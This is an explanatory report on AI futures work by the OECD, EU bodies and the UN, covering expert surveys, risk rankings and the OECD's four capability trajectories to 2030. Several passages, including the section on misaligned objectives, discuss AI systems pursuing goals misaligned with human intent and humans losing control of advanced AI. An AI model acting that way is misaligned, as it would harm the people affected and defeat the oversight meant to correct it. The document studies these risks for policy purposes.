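# AI futures scenarios from the OECD, the EU and UN bodies

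## The institutions, their reports and what a scenario is

Since 2023 several intergovernmental organisations have published studies of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop and what governments could do about it. Most come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the institutions of the European Union or the United Nations. Some describe alternative futures, usually for 2030 or 2040. Others collect expert opinion, extend past trends, model the economy or assess existing research. Their readers are mainly ministers and civil servants, who have to write laws and budgets for AI although nobody can predict with much confidence how it will develop over the next few years.

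### Who publishes

The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compare their policies and agree on common standards. It cannot make law. As the OECD explains in the concept note for its AI futures group, a Council leads its decision-making and oversees committees, which have working parties of national delegates for narrower subjects. The Secretariat, its permanent staff, does the daily research and drafting. The OECD's AI work belongs to the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which takes direction from a Working Party on AI Governance, and its futures work also involves a Strategic Foresight Unit in the Secretary-General's office. Staff can publish a working paper under their own names, but the Council has to adopt a formal OECD standard, and it decides by consensus.

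The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and oversees their application. A college of 27 commissioners, one from each member state, makes its political decisions. Most of its staff are career officials, including the scientists of the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. The elected European Parliament amends and passes laws together with ministers from the member states, and has its own researchers to brief its members. A proposal for a law needs the commissioners' agreement and a parliamentary resolution needs a vote, but a research report from either institution needs neither. Both institutions belong to the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a foresight network of nine EU institutions and bodies.

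The United Nations has 193 member states, which have equal votes in its General Assembly, and a Secretariat led by the Secretary-General. Agencies such as UNESCO have their own governing bodies. Two specially created bodies, rather than diplomats or UN staff, wrote the organisation's two main reports on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the first, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, for twelve months from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. In 2025 the General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a standing group of 40 experts. The panel's members, rather than the governments that created it, decide what goes into its reports. Its first report, from July 2026, is preliminary,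 and the United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive one in 2027.

### What official weight a report has

The logo on a report's cover does not show who endorses its contents. Secretariat working papers carry the least official weight. One of them, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), sets out the OECD's scenarios for AI progress, but readers are asked in a notice at the front not to report the paper as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. The opinions are the authors' own, although governments contributed. The paper bears a reference code for national delegations, and the authors thank nine of them, including those of Brazil and the United Kingdom, for their input.

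The Commission often pays a consultancy or research institute for a study, which normally opens with a notice that the views are the contractor's. Reports by the Commission's own scientists carry much the same disclaimer. The Joint Research Centre's *Reference foresight scenarios of the global standing of the European Union* (2023) and *Generative AI Outlook Report* (2025) both open with a warning that the contents may not reflect the Commission's position. Under its disclaimer, ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2040* (2024) binds none of the nine participating institutions.

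Experts who serve in a personal capacity speak for neither their governments nor their employers, so ministries need not defend the text and have not promised to act on it. The Advisory Body's final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents what its members call a majority consensus. The members of the later panel claim a "broad consensus" in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Both groups affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". Individual members may therefore reject particular sentences, and readers cannot find out who rejects which ones. The Secretary-General asked the Advisory Body for recommendations, whereas the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

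A text commits governments only if they adopt it, and even then the commitment is often only political. Adopted texts include the OECD AI Principles of 2019 and the UN General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, which contain principles and requests but no scenarios. Governments have not adopted any of the foresight reports. It would be wrong to report the 2026 scenarios as OECD predictions, because the OECD has not endorsed them and they are not predictions.

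### Scenarios, forecasts and related terms

Strategic foresight is structured work on several possible futures, meant to test and improve decisions that people have to make now. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) describes its purpose as more about awareness of a changing context than about predicting events. A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, usually part of a set and without a probability. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that people can later score for accuracy.

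Suppose a foreign ministry employs 200 translators and has to decide this year whether to train 50 more. A forecaster might give a 70% chance that software will translate most of the ministry's documents in 2030 with no human revision. In January 2031, somebody can check the forecast by counting the documents. One common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's penalty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happened and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it did not.

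A scenario writer would give the ministry a set of stories instead. In one, translation software stops improving in 2027 and still makes rare but serious errors, so the ministry needs every translator it has. In another, the software is excellent but belongs to foreign companies, and the ministry keeps human translators only for secret documents. The writer assigns no probability to either story. The ministry has to ask which training plan would be acceptable in both, and it may find that teaching 20 people to revise machine output is a better choice than training 50 translators or none.

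The drawback of not presenting scenarios as likely is that events cannot prove them wrong, so they cannot be judged by their accuracy, as forecasts are. A set of scenarios can still be judged by whether it leaves out something important and whether reading it helped anyone make better decisions.

The Joint Research Centre defines scenarios strictly, as neither predictions nor projections from the past. It also distinguishes exploratory scenarios, which describe what could happen, from normative ones, which start from a desirable end point. Its own four scenarios are exploratory and concern the EU's standing in the world in 2040, and technology is one of several themes. More than 100 experts took part over two and a half years. They examined forces that decision-makers cannot directly influence, such as climate change and the geopolitical position of other countries, and then how these would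 affect the surroundings that decision-makers can influence. Users are meant to consider all four scenarios together, for example by checking whether a proposed policy would work in each.

Hobbs and colleagues also assign no probabilities to their scenarios, but they are less strict and add trend extrapolations, including figures for the length of task that AI systems might complete by mid-2030. Readers in 2030 will be able to see which scenario came closest to what happened.

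Some of the work, such as horizon scanning and expert elicitation, comes before any scenario. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. Expert elicitation means collecting specialists' judgments, by survey or interview, under a fixed procedure. The labels overlap in practice. In May 2024 the office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries and asked them, among other things, to rate their concern about 14 areas of harm. The UN advisory body presents the survey as part of a horizon-scanning exercise, though a questionnaire with fixed ratings would ordinarily count as expert elicitation.

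Several technical terms recur in this literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across those tasks. Training compute is the amount of computation that developers use to set a model's internal parameters from data. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for the leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people.

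Even within the OECD, the meaning of "AGI" varies. In its concept note, the OECD describes a stage at which AI could exceed human-level intelligence across a broad spectrum of activities, which is close to superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues offer a definition that requires at least human-level performance on each of nine OECD capability scales. Two of those scales cover physical manipulation and robotics, so a system that outperformed every human only at desk work would not qualify.

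### The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures

One advisory group took part in much of the OECD's work on the subject. Its page, the OECD's *AI Futures*, traces the series of meetings back to a January 2022 roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on AI by 2032. On 20 October 2022, some weeks before the release of ChatGPT, OECD staff held a closed discussion with a small group of outside experts, including people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The meeting was part of a wider OECD project on existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. According to the OECD's summary (2023), participants agreed that AI could produce critical and potentially existential risks and that these merited governments' attention. In May 2023, under a mandate from the G7 group of large advanced economies, staff brought together the new advisory group's co-chairs and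 candidate members for the discussion recorded in the OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023).

The group, which had 54 expert members from at least 21 countries, first met on 13 July 2023 (OECD, 2023). Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a foresight official in the German labour ministry. Participants included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and people from the digital-rights organisation Access Now and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The group was to assess future AI milestones, benefits, risks and solutions so that policymakers could act early. Members planned to first review possible benefits, risks and policies and choose priorities among them. They would then research those priorities and develop scenarios about them, look for gaps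 in governance, and finally make recommendations to governments.

Meetings were to last 90 minutes and take place every six to eight weeks, normally under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it. At the first meeting, members agreed to respect diverging views instead of forcing a moderate consensus. They disagreed about the potential for AGI, whether it might bring existential risks, and how much attention such questions deserve compared with the present harms of narrower systems. Some valued scenario planning highly, while others did not want the group to limit itself to that.

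The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) says the stocktaking led to a survey of 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions, which OECD staff ran from August 2023. By the fifth meeting, the co-chairs and the Secretariat regarded this mapping and ranking as the first year's achievement and proposed narrower "deep dives" for the second, according to the OECD (2024).

### A description to test

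This literature is often described as putting benefits and governance gaps first and catastrophe last, and the structure of two reports helps explain why. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), which drew on the Expert Group's insights, lists ten benefits before ten risks. The summary of the United Nations advisory body's report begins with AI's potential for good and soon turns to a "global governance deficit".

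However, the order in which topics appear is weak evidence of how much weight they are given, and some of the record suggests that these institutions take catastrophic risks seriously. The OECD group had a project on existential risk in its background. In the post announcing the group on the OECD's site, the co-chairs wrote that expert opinion ranged from a golden age to an extinction-level risk, and they listed an inability to control superhuman intelligence among the risks under study. The summary of the United Nations panel's 2026 report explicitly mentions catastrophic outcomes.

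The description therefore needs testing, and it combines two claims, one about whether the reports cover catastrophe and one about whether that coverage affects their scenarios and recommendations. Reports might omit catastrophe or put it where few officials will read it. Or they might discuss it openly but offer the same scenarios and recommendations they would have offered without it. Evidence against the first claim doesn't refute the second.

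The table lists the main exercises by date. Two of them, the reference scenarios and the ESPAS report, concern Europe's future as a whole. "Open" means the work has no single end year.

| Exercise | Body | Year | Method | Horizon | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of future AI risks | OECD | 2023 (held October 2022) | Closed expert workshop | Open | None |
| Reference foresight scenarios | Joint Research Centre | 2023 | Workshops and interviews, over 100 experts | 2040 | 4 |
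| Expert Group survey | OECD | 2023 (from August) | Expert survey, 131 items | Open | None |
| *Global Trends to 2040* | ESPAS | 2024 (April) | Trend analysis with horizon scanning | 2040 | None; ten trend areas |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | United Nations advisory body | 2024 (September) | Expert deliberation, consultations, survey of 348 experts | Open | None |
| *Assessing potential future AI risks, benefits and policy imperatives* | OECD | 2024 (November) | Research review with Expert Group input | Open | None |
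| *Generative AI Outlook Report* | Joint Research Centre | 2025 (June) | In-house research review | Open | None |
| *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* | OECD (Hobbs and colleagues) | 2026 (February) | Literature, interviews, foresight methods, trend extrapolation | 2030 | 4, with 8 variants |
| *Preliminary Report* | United Nations scientific panel | 2026 (July) | Panel assessment of evidence | Open | None |

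## Expert surveys of future benefits, risks and policies

In some of these exercises, specialists rated items on a list. The OECD surveyed the members of its Expert Group on AI Futures in 2023. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body commissioned two surveys of invited experts around the world, one about risks and one about opportunities. The OECD turned its ratings into lists of priorities for governments, and the Advisory Body cited its percentages as a sign that experts felt some urgency. The results are mostly a record of what a selected group of people thought governments should worry about or hope for, rather than a forecast.

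### How the OECD gathered and rated its items

OECD staff collected items from published research and from earlier workshops and roundtables. Members of the group then suggested changes and checked the list before anyone rated it. The final list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions", or possible policy responses. Staff showed the group some early results on 18 and 20 September 2023, a few weeks after the survey opened.

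Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and again for actionability, following instructions that the OECD reproduces in its summary of the September meetings. The importance score measured how much it matters that governments focus on the item. A 4 stood for a somewhat important issue, an 8 for one of the most important issues facing governments, and a 10 for the most important of all. For actionability, members had to assume that political will existed and judge how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, preferably with the next 10 to 20 years in mind. A 0 meant that governments could do nothing useful even together, and a 10 meant that they were nearly certain to succeed almost completely.

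The instructions told members to weigh the size of an impact together with its probability, which limits what readers can learn from the importance score. For example, suppose one risk has a 60% chance of costing a country 1% of its income, and another has a 1% chance of costing it 60%. Both have an expected loss of 0.6% of income. A member who multiplied probability by impact would give them the same score, and readers could not tell from it which risk was likely and which was unlikely but ruinous.

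Staff plotted the items by importance and actionability on a four-quadrant chart. Items that scored high on both were "policy opportunities", and important items that looked hard to act on needed "heightened attention". Less important items were either "nice to haves" or "not high priority", depending on how actionable they were. Some members worried that readers would mistake low actionability for low priority, and the OECD agreed to explain the difference in its reports.

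Staff also calculated the variance of each item's scores to measure disagreement. If ten members give an item a 7, the mean is 7 and the variance is 0. If five members give another item a 10 and five give it a 4, the mean is still 7, but the variance is 9. A ranking by mean score would place the two items level and hide the sharp disagreement over the second.

The September summary does not include the number of respondents. The group had grown to more than 65 members by June 2024, so the total was probably in the dozens at most. The summary also has no item scores, because the results were still changing as members sent in answers.

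It does report some early results indirectly. To prepare a later scenario exercise, staff took the top fifth of the items by importance, which would be about 26, and looked for themes among those also in the top half for actionability. The themes included control over the training and release of high-risk models, technical tools for safe and ethical AI, international cooperation, and limits on the concentration of power. Members had also rated risks as somewhat more important than benefits.

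### The three final lists

By June 2024 the list had lost five risks and one policy option, leaving 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD does not explain in its summary of that month's meeting whether staff had merged or dropped the missing items. It had planned two reports on the results but now had one draft, in which it selected the "top 10 most important items" of each kind and compared them with what governments were already doing.

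That phrase is the only ranking rule in the summary. Taken literally, it means that the selection was based on importance and not on actionability, whereas the two-part filter of the previous September used both. Members commented on the draft, and government delegates in the Working Party on AI Governance were to review it once the Secretariat had revised it. The OECD published the report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, on 14 November 2024.

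The table follows the order of the lists in *AI's potential futures*, an OECD blog post about the report. The post numbers the items but gives no scores, so the numbers may not be ranks.

| No. | Benefits | Risks | Policy priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyber threats | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| 2 | Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses ("red lines") |
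| 3 | Less poverty and inequality | Competitive race dynamics | Transparency through disclosure |
| 4 | Progress on global challenges such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| 5 | Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Action against race dynamics |
| 6 | Better production and distribution of information | Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Investment in AI safety research |
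| 7 | Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance and loss of privacy | Preparation of the workforce |
| 8 | Better job quality | Governments unable to keep up with the technology | Support for civil society |
| 9 | Empowered citizens and civil society | Opacity and weak accountability | Action against excessive concentration of power |
| 10 | Transparent and accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits |

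Inequality appears among both the benefits and the risks. According to the post, AI could reduce poverty if people share the gains widely, but could widen the gap between rich and poor if governments do nothing. Some entries cover very different futures. For economic growth, the post cites estimates ranging from a 1–7% rise in global output by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over several decades if someone builds AGI. A member who rated growth highly could have had either in mind.

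Without the scores, readers cannot tell how close the eleventh risk came to making the top ten. With a few dozen respondents, one or two extra answers could have reversed a small gap between the tenth and eleventh risks.

### What members disagreed about

At the September 2023 meetings, some members suspected that survey respondents had favoured subjects they already understood, which might explain why items about AI safety did well. Others noted that the survey covered the impact of AI but had little on the speed of its development, even though governments can respond better to gradual change. OECD staff replied that they planned forecasting work on time horizons. In June 2024 they introduced an experimental exercise, run with the forecasting company Hypermind, to estimate the probability of some of the benefits and risks the group had identified. It was meant to compare the experts' answers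 with those of "superforecasters", people with good track records in forecasting who are not necessarily AI specialists.

Members also disagreed about policy. One wanted to prioritise debate about AI's broad effects on society over narrower safety questions, partly because countries in the Global South have different needs. Another accepted governance as the final goal but considered safety work a necessary step towards it. Members also disagreed about whether nuclear treaties were a useful model. One critic of the comparison objected that AI's harms are invisible, and others replied that radiation is invisible too. Members agreed more readily that a full ban on advanced systems would do harm and that more controlled release might help.

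By June 2024, members were most divided over AGI. Several asked what governments should do if it arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some company leaders were predicting, and wanted separate work on keeping such systems under control. Others doubted that AGI was a coherent idea. One complained that large technology companies often drive the discussion to raise money. Another proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically while familiar faults, such as invented facts, remain.

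A ranked list cannot show this kind of disagreement among experts. The group discussed the problem on 14 November 2024, the day the OECD published the report. Participants wanted publications to reflect the disagreement, and one suggested presenting the distribution of answers instead of looking for consensus (OECD, 2025). At the same meeting, presenters gave preliminary results from a separate OECD survey on thresholds, the levels of risk or capability at which stricter rules would start to apply. The published count for that survey was 166 participants, plus 45 in a public consultation.

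### Misaligned objectives, from the longlist to the final text

The risk that an AI system pursues objectives that don't match what people want is near the centre of the debate about catastrophe. The September 2023 summary does not reproduce the 131 items, including the one on this risk, but the idea is recognisable in the early theme of technical tools for safe AI and in the remark that safety items had done well.

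The OECD discussed the subject at more length in *The future of artificial intelligence*, a chapter of its *Digital Economy Outlook 2024*. According to the chapter, some experts argue that humans could lose control of AGI because it is difficult to align machines with human preferences. The chapter adds that the plausibility of AGI is disputed and that many risks do not depend on it. In June, the Expert Group's leaders proposed "loss of control" as an example of a disagreement that the group could explain to policymakers.

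Misalignment is one of the ten risks that were kept, and it appears fourth in the blog post. The entry begins with the difficulty of specifying objectives that fully match human intent and values. Its example is a system for screening job applicants that learns from past hiring decisions and repeats their discrimination. It then warns that misalignment could lead to harmful actions as AI becomes more autonomous, "including possible catastrophic consequences". The entry does not mention AGI or loss of control. The post mentions AGI only in the passage on economic growth, as a reason to expect more output.

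The report's abstract names five of the ten risks but omits misaligned objectives, so an official who read only the abstract would not learn that the experts had chosen it. The OECD did include catastrophe, but the danger is harder to recognise in the post than in the earlier chapter.

The risk of people losing control of AI systems had some effect on the OECD's recommendations. The safety research that the OECD wants governments to fund includes work on alignment with human values, and its proposed common safety standards are meant to stop competition from encouraging unsafe practices. But both measures would also be reasonable responses to biased hiring software or careless product launches, and nothing in the ten priorities is specific to a system that people can no longer control.

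### The UN's Risk Global Pulse Check

In its final report, the United Nations Advisory Body calls a comprehensive and permanent list of risks a "fool's errand" and prefers to ask who is vulnerable to harm. It still had its own list of 14 areas of harm in the Pulse Check, the technology envoy's survey, which was open from 13 to 25 May 2024.

The envoy's office invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's contacts, including participants in the body's earlier consultations. The office kept adding people while the survey was open, particularly from less represented regions, through referrals from early respondents and through regional networks. The 348 respondents were 191 men, 155 women and 2 non-binary people.

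Of the respondents, 175 were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group, a UN voting group that also includes the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey. Another 67 were from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe. The Western share was higher by residence, at 57%. Seventy-two respondents were from the United States and 14 were from China.

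For the main question, respondents rated their concern that existing or new harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" over the next 18 months, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). They answered once for AI in general and once for each of the 14 areas. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned, and half said that their concern had grown in the previous three months. Compared with those three months, 74% expected the technology to progress faster and 89% expected faster adoption.

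The table shows the share who were concerned or very concerned about each area, and the mean scores by region and gender.

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Western group | Other regions | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 | 4.43 |
| Use in armed conflict by states | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 | 3.95 | 4.28 |
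| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Discrimination and disenfranchisement | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 | 3.61 | 4.21 |
| State use that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.98 |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 | 3.48 | 3.92 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 | 3.50 | 3.97 |
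| Environmental harms | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.83 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.72 |
| Harms to labour | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 | 3.37 | 3.53 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.01 | 3.26 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 | 2.88 | 3.16 |

Women were more concerned than men in every area, most of all about human rights violations and discrimination. Their overall concern was also higher both among respondents who reported expertise in training or developing AI and among those who did not, so technical background alone does not seem to explain the difference. The 127 respondents with such expertise, 83 of whom were men, were slightly less worried about most areas.

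Non-Western respondents were more concerned than Western ones in 12 of the 14 areas. African and Latin American respondents rated military use by states at 4.45 and 4.43 on average, compared with 4.03 among Western respondents. Latin Americans also rated harms to labour at 3.96, about half a point above the average for the whole sample, although that result is based on about 30 people.

Unintended autonomous actions, the area that included loss of human control, had one of the widest regional gaps, with a non-Western average of 3.28 and a Western average of 2.95. This is weak evidence against some critics' claim that fear of losing control of AI is a preoccupation of rich Western countries, because the sample was not random and both groups still placed the subject near the bottom.

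### The UN's opportunity scan

The envoy's office ran the companion survey from 9 to 21 August 2024, a few weeks before the Advisory Body published its final report. It invited over 1,000 people, again through its own contacts, and also through the networks of two UN agencies. Only 121 people from 38 countries answered, at most about 12% of those invited. About 60% were men, and 58 people were from the Western group.

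The questions covered only positive effects. Respondents rated AI's contribution to economic activity, to scientific discovery and to 14 of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. They first rated the effects so far, based on examples they knew of, and then the effects they expected in the next three years. The scale ran from 1 (no positive impact) through 2 (minor impact), 3 (positive impact) and 4 (major impact) to 5 (transformative impact). The 78 respondents who reported knowledge of poorer countries answered the same questions about those countries.

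| Contribution of AI | Richer countries, so far | Richer countries, next three years | Poorer countries, so far | Poorer countries, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | 3.31 | 3.25 | 2.08 | 2.29 |
| Economic activity | 3.00 | 2.96 | 2.17 | 2.40 |
| Health | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.15 | 2.09 |
| Education | 2.42 | 2.67 | 2.09 | 2.11 |
| Gender equality | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
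| Reduced inequalities | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.47 |

Respondents expected poorer countries to gain less on every count. They also expected surprisingly little change. In richer countries, the scores for AI's future contributions to science and economic activity are slightly below the scores for what it had already done, even though most people in the May survey had expected AI to speed up. This may be partly because the questions about the past concerned known examples, while the others concerned future contributions, so small differences between the columns mean little.

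Respondents also estimated the date by which they were 50% confident that AI would have a major impact in each field. This was the closest the UN came to asking for a forecast, but the survey annex contains no chart of the answers.

### What the answers can and cannot support

These surveys are reasonable evidence of what the invited people cared about. They cannot show what AI experts in general believe, because nobody drew a random sample of them, and it would be hard to say who counts as one. The United Nations body describes its 348 respondents as a "strong, balanced global sample". About half have Western nationalities, but the Western group has only 29 of the UN's 193 member states. Referrals are a sensible way to reach experts where an office has few contacts, but people tend to recommend others they know, who may well share their views.

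The OECD's sample was narrower, since only its own advisory group took part. Some speakers had raised a related concern at the group's first meeting, fearing that the OECD would set standards that developing countries would have to accept, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). Neither organisation surveyed the general public about these lists. In November 2024, participants in the OECD group called for more attention to people's own expectations of the future and noted that UN projects had exposed gaps there.

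The wording of the questions also matters. Someone who thought AI surveillance was already terrible, but unlikely to get much worse by late 2025, could truthfully have told the UN that they were not concerned. The 18-month limit also makes the survey a poor guide to opinion about catastrophic risks, because most people who fear those risks associate them with more capable systems than those of 2024. The 42% figure therefore does not prove that experts consider loss of control a minor problem. Some of those who worried about unintended harms were already looking ahead, and one in six of the very concerned named AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as a trend likely to have surprising or significant effects.

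The survey answers are also dated. Members of the OECD group began rating their items in August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the priorities came out 15 months later. The Pulse Check covers a period that ended in November 2025. Both surveys record opinions about systems that developers have long since replaced, and there is no way to know how the same people would answer now. In 2023, members suggested repeating the OECD survey to see how opinions changed, but staff promised only to consider it.

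### Where the two rankings differ

The risks identified by the UN and the OECD overlap a good deal. Disinformation ranks first in the UN list and is among the OECD's ten risks, and both organisations' experts worried about malicious use, surveillance and the concentration of power.

The clearest difference is that the use of AI in armed conflict came second in the UN survey but is absent from the OECD's ten. The most likely reason is that peace and security are central to the UN, while the OECD deals with economic and social policy rather than defence. Without the 131 items, one cannot tell whether the OECD's experts gave military use a low score or were never asked about it.

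The OECD's list of ten risks includes misaligned objectives, while the closest equivalent on the UN's list, unintended autonomous actions, ranked 13th out of 14. The time horizon probably explains much of the difference, because the OECD's experts were considering the longer term and could give weight to an unlikely but very large disaster. The make-up of the OECD group may also have contributed, since one of its co-chairs, Stuart Russell, directs a research centre on human-compatible AI.

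But part of the difference comes from how the two organisations categorised harms. The OECD used biased hiring software as its example of misalignment, while the UN survey used biased hiring as an example of discrimination, which worried 67% of respondents. If the UN had grouped harms as the OECD did, some of that concern would have counted towards misalignment and the two rankings would look more alike.

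The OECD's list also includes causes of harm or obstacles to preventing it, such as race dynamics, opaque systems and governments that cannot keep up. The UN's list has no equivalent, since its entries are mostly misuses of AI or damage that people would suffer. Two of the UN's entries, the environment and intellectual property, have no entry of their own among the OECD's ten risks, although more than half of the UN's respondents were concerned about each.

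Both groups put science and economic growth near the top of the benefits. Their results on inequality differ but are compatible, because the OECD asked how important it was for governments to focus on a benefit, while the UN asked how much AI would contribute to it. Reducing poverty and inequality is third on the OECD's list of benefits. In the UN scan, reduced inequality had the lowest score of all 16 items for richer countries, both so far and for the next three years. A respondent could sensibly have answered 8 out of 10 to the OECD's question and "minor" to the UN's.

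## The OECD's four trajectories to 2030

The surveys recorded what experts wanted governments to attend to, but officials also need some idea of how capable AI will be by the time a policy takes effect. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs and colleagues, describes four courses for the most capable AI systems, in which progress might stall, slow, continue or accelerate. They conclude that their evidence, which runs to October 2025, is too weak to rule out any of the four. The best systems of 2030 would resemble those of 2025 if progress stalls, and would match or outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work if it accelerates.

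### How the authors built the scenarios

The scenarios draw on research into AI performance and the inputs to AI development, such as chips, data and electricity, and on interviews with nine specialists from Europe, Asia and the Americas, most of them professors of computer science or robotics. The interviewees included Expert Group co-chair Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Hiroshi Ishiguro, who runs a robotics laboratory at Osaka University. The interviewers asked what the best systems would do reliably by 2030, what they would still fail at and how much human help they would need. They also asked when, if ever, AI would exceed human performance at most things with little or no human input. The Expert Group then reviewed the draft scenarios.

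The foresight methods included horizon scanning, technology road-mapping (setting out the steps by which a technology might advance) and driver mapping (listing the forces that could speed a trend up or hold it back). Hobbs and colleagues do not describe these exercises, which presumably produced their list of ten uncertainties. Six concern abilities, such as memory and physical skill, and four concern the inputs to AI development. As a supplement, they also extended past trends in the length of task that AI can complete.

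AI progress to 2030 depends heavily on whether larger models keep getting better. Over the past decade, developers made most of their progress by training larger models on more data with more computation. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that this growth can continue until about 2030, when one training run might use 10,000 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a run might draw 6 gigawatts of power, compared with roughly 20 gigawatts for all the data centres in the United States at the time of the estimate. Nobody knows whether the gains from training at this scale will justify the cost.

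Developers have also turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and gets a reward for reasoning that leads to the right answer. This has worked very well in mathematics and coding. It may work less well for teaching a class or designing a building, where nobody can check the result automatically.

AI might also speed up its own development, but the evidence as of October 2025 was conflicting. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that coding assistants made developers 26% faster. In another trial, AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster.

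### The nine capability scales

Hobbs and colleagues described the 2030 systems using nine scales from another OECD project. Each scale has five levels, as the OECD explains in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025). Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving documents in a web search, and level 5 covers AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. A rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. The raters relied on tests where good ones exist, as in language and vision, and on expert judgment elsewhere. The project took five years, and its technical report had 32 expert authors and 25 reviewers, by the OECD's count.

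The table shows the ratings for late 2024 and the hypothetical scores for 2030.

| Capability | What it covers | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing speech and text | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | Reading and answering social cues | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
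| Creativity | Novel, valuable and surprising work | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and confidence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and recalling information | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | Interpreting varied scenes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
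| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in natural surroundings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The ratings describe the whole field rather than one product, so a 3 for language and a 2 for robotics may belong to different machines. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. Hobbs and colleagues label the increases in each scenario as changes "from 2025", but the raters finished in November 2024. The stall scenario therefore uses 2024 scores for systems like those of 2025, which would be right only if nothing important had changed in between. The OECD planned a first update of the ratings for early 2026.

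The paper also does not explain how each story was turned into a score. The scores are its authors' informed judgments of what each story would mean on the scales, so the difference between a 3 and a 4 is not a measurement.

### The four stories

If progress stalls, AI reaches a plateau soon after 2025. Companies still build new products on the existing models, and more people use them. The systems answer factual questions well but still invent some answers, and they need detailed instructions and checking. They lose track of what they are doing on long tasks and cannot really learn from experience. This could happen because larger models stop improving, because investors withdraw, or because of public caution or government policy. The historical comparison is with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The comparison is loose,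 since engineers know why airliners stopped getting faster, whereas the limits in this scenario are hypothetical. As evidence for a stall, the OECD paper cites signs that extra scale was already bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped, and the earlier "winters" in which AI research stagnated. As evidence against, it says that some useful new algorithms are likely to appear within five years, and that even disappointing returns would bring some improvement.

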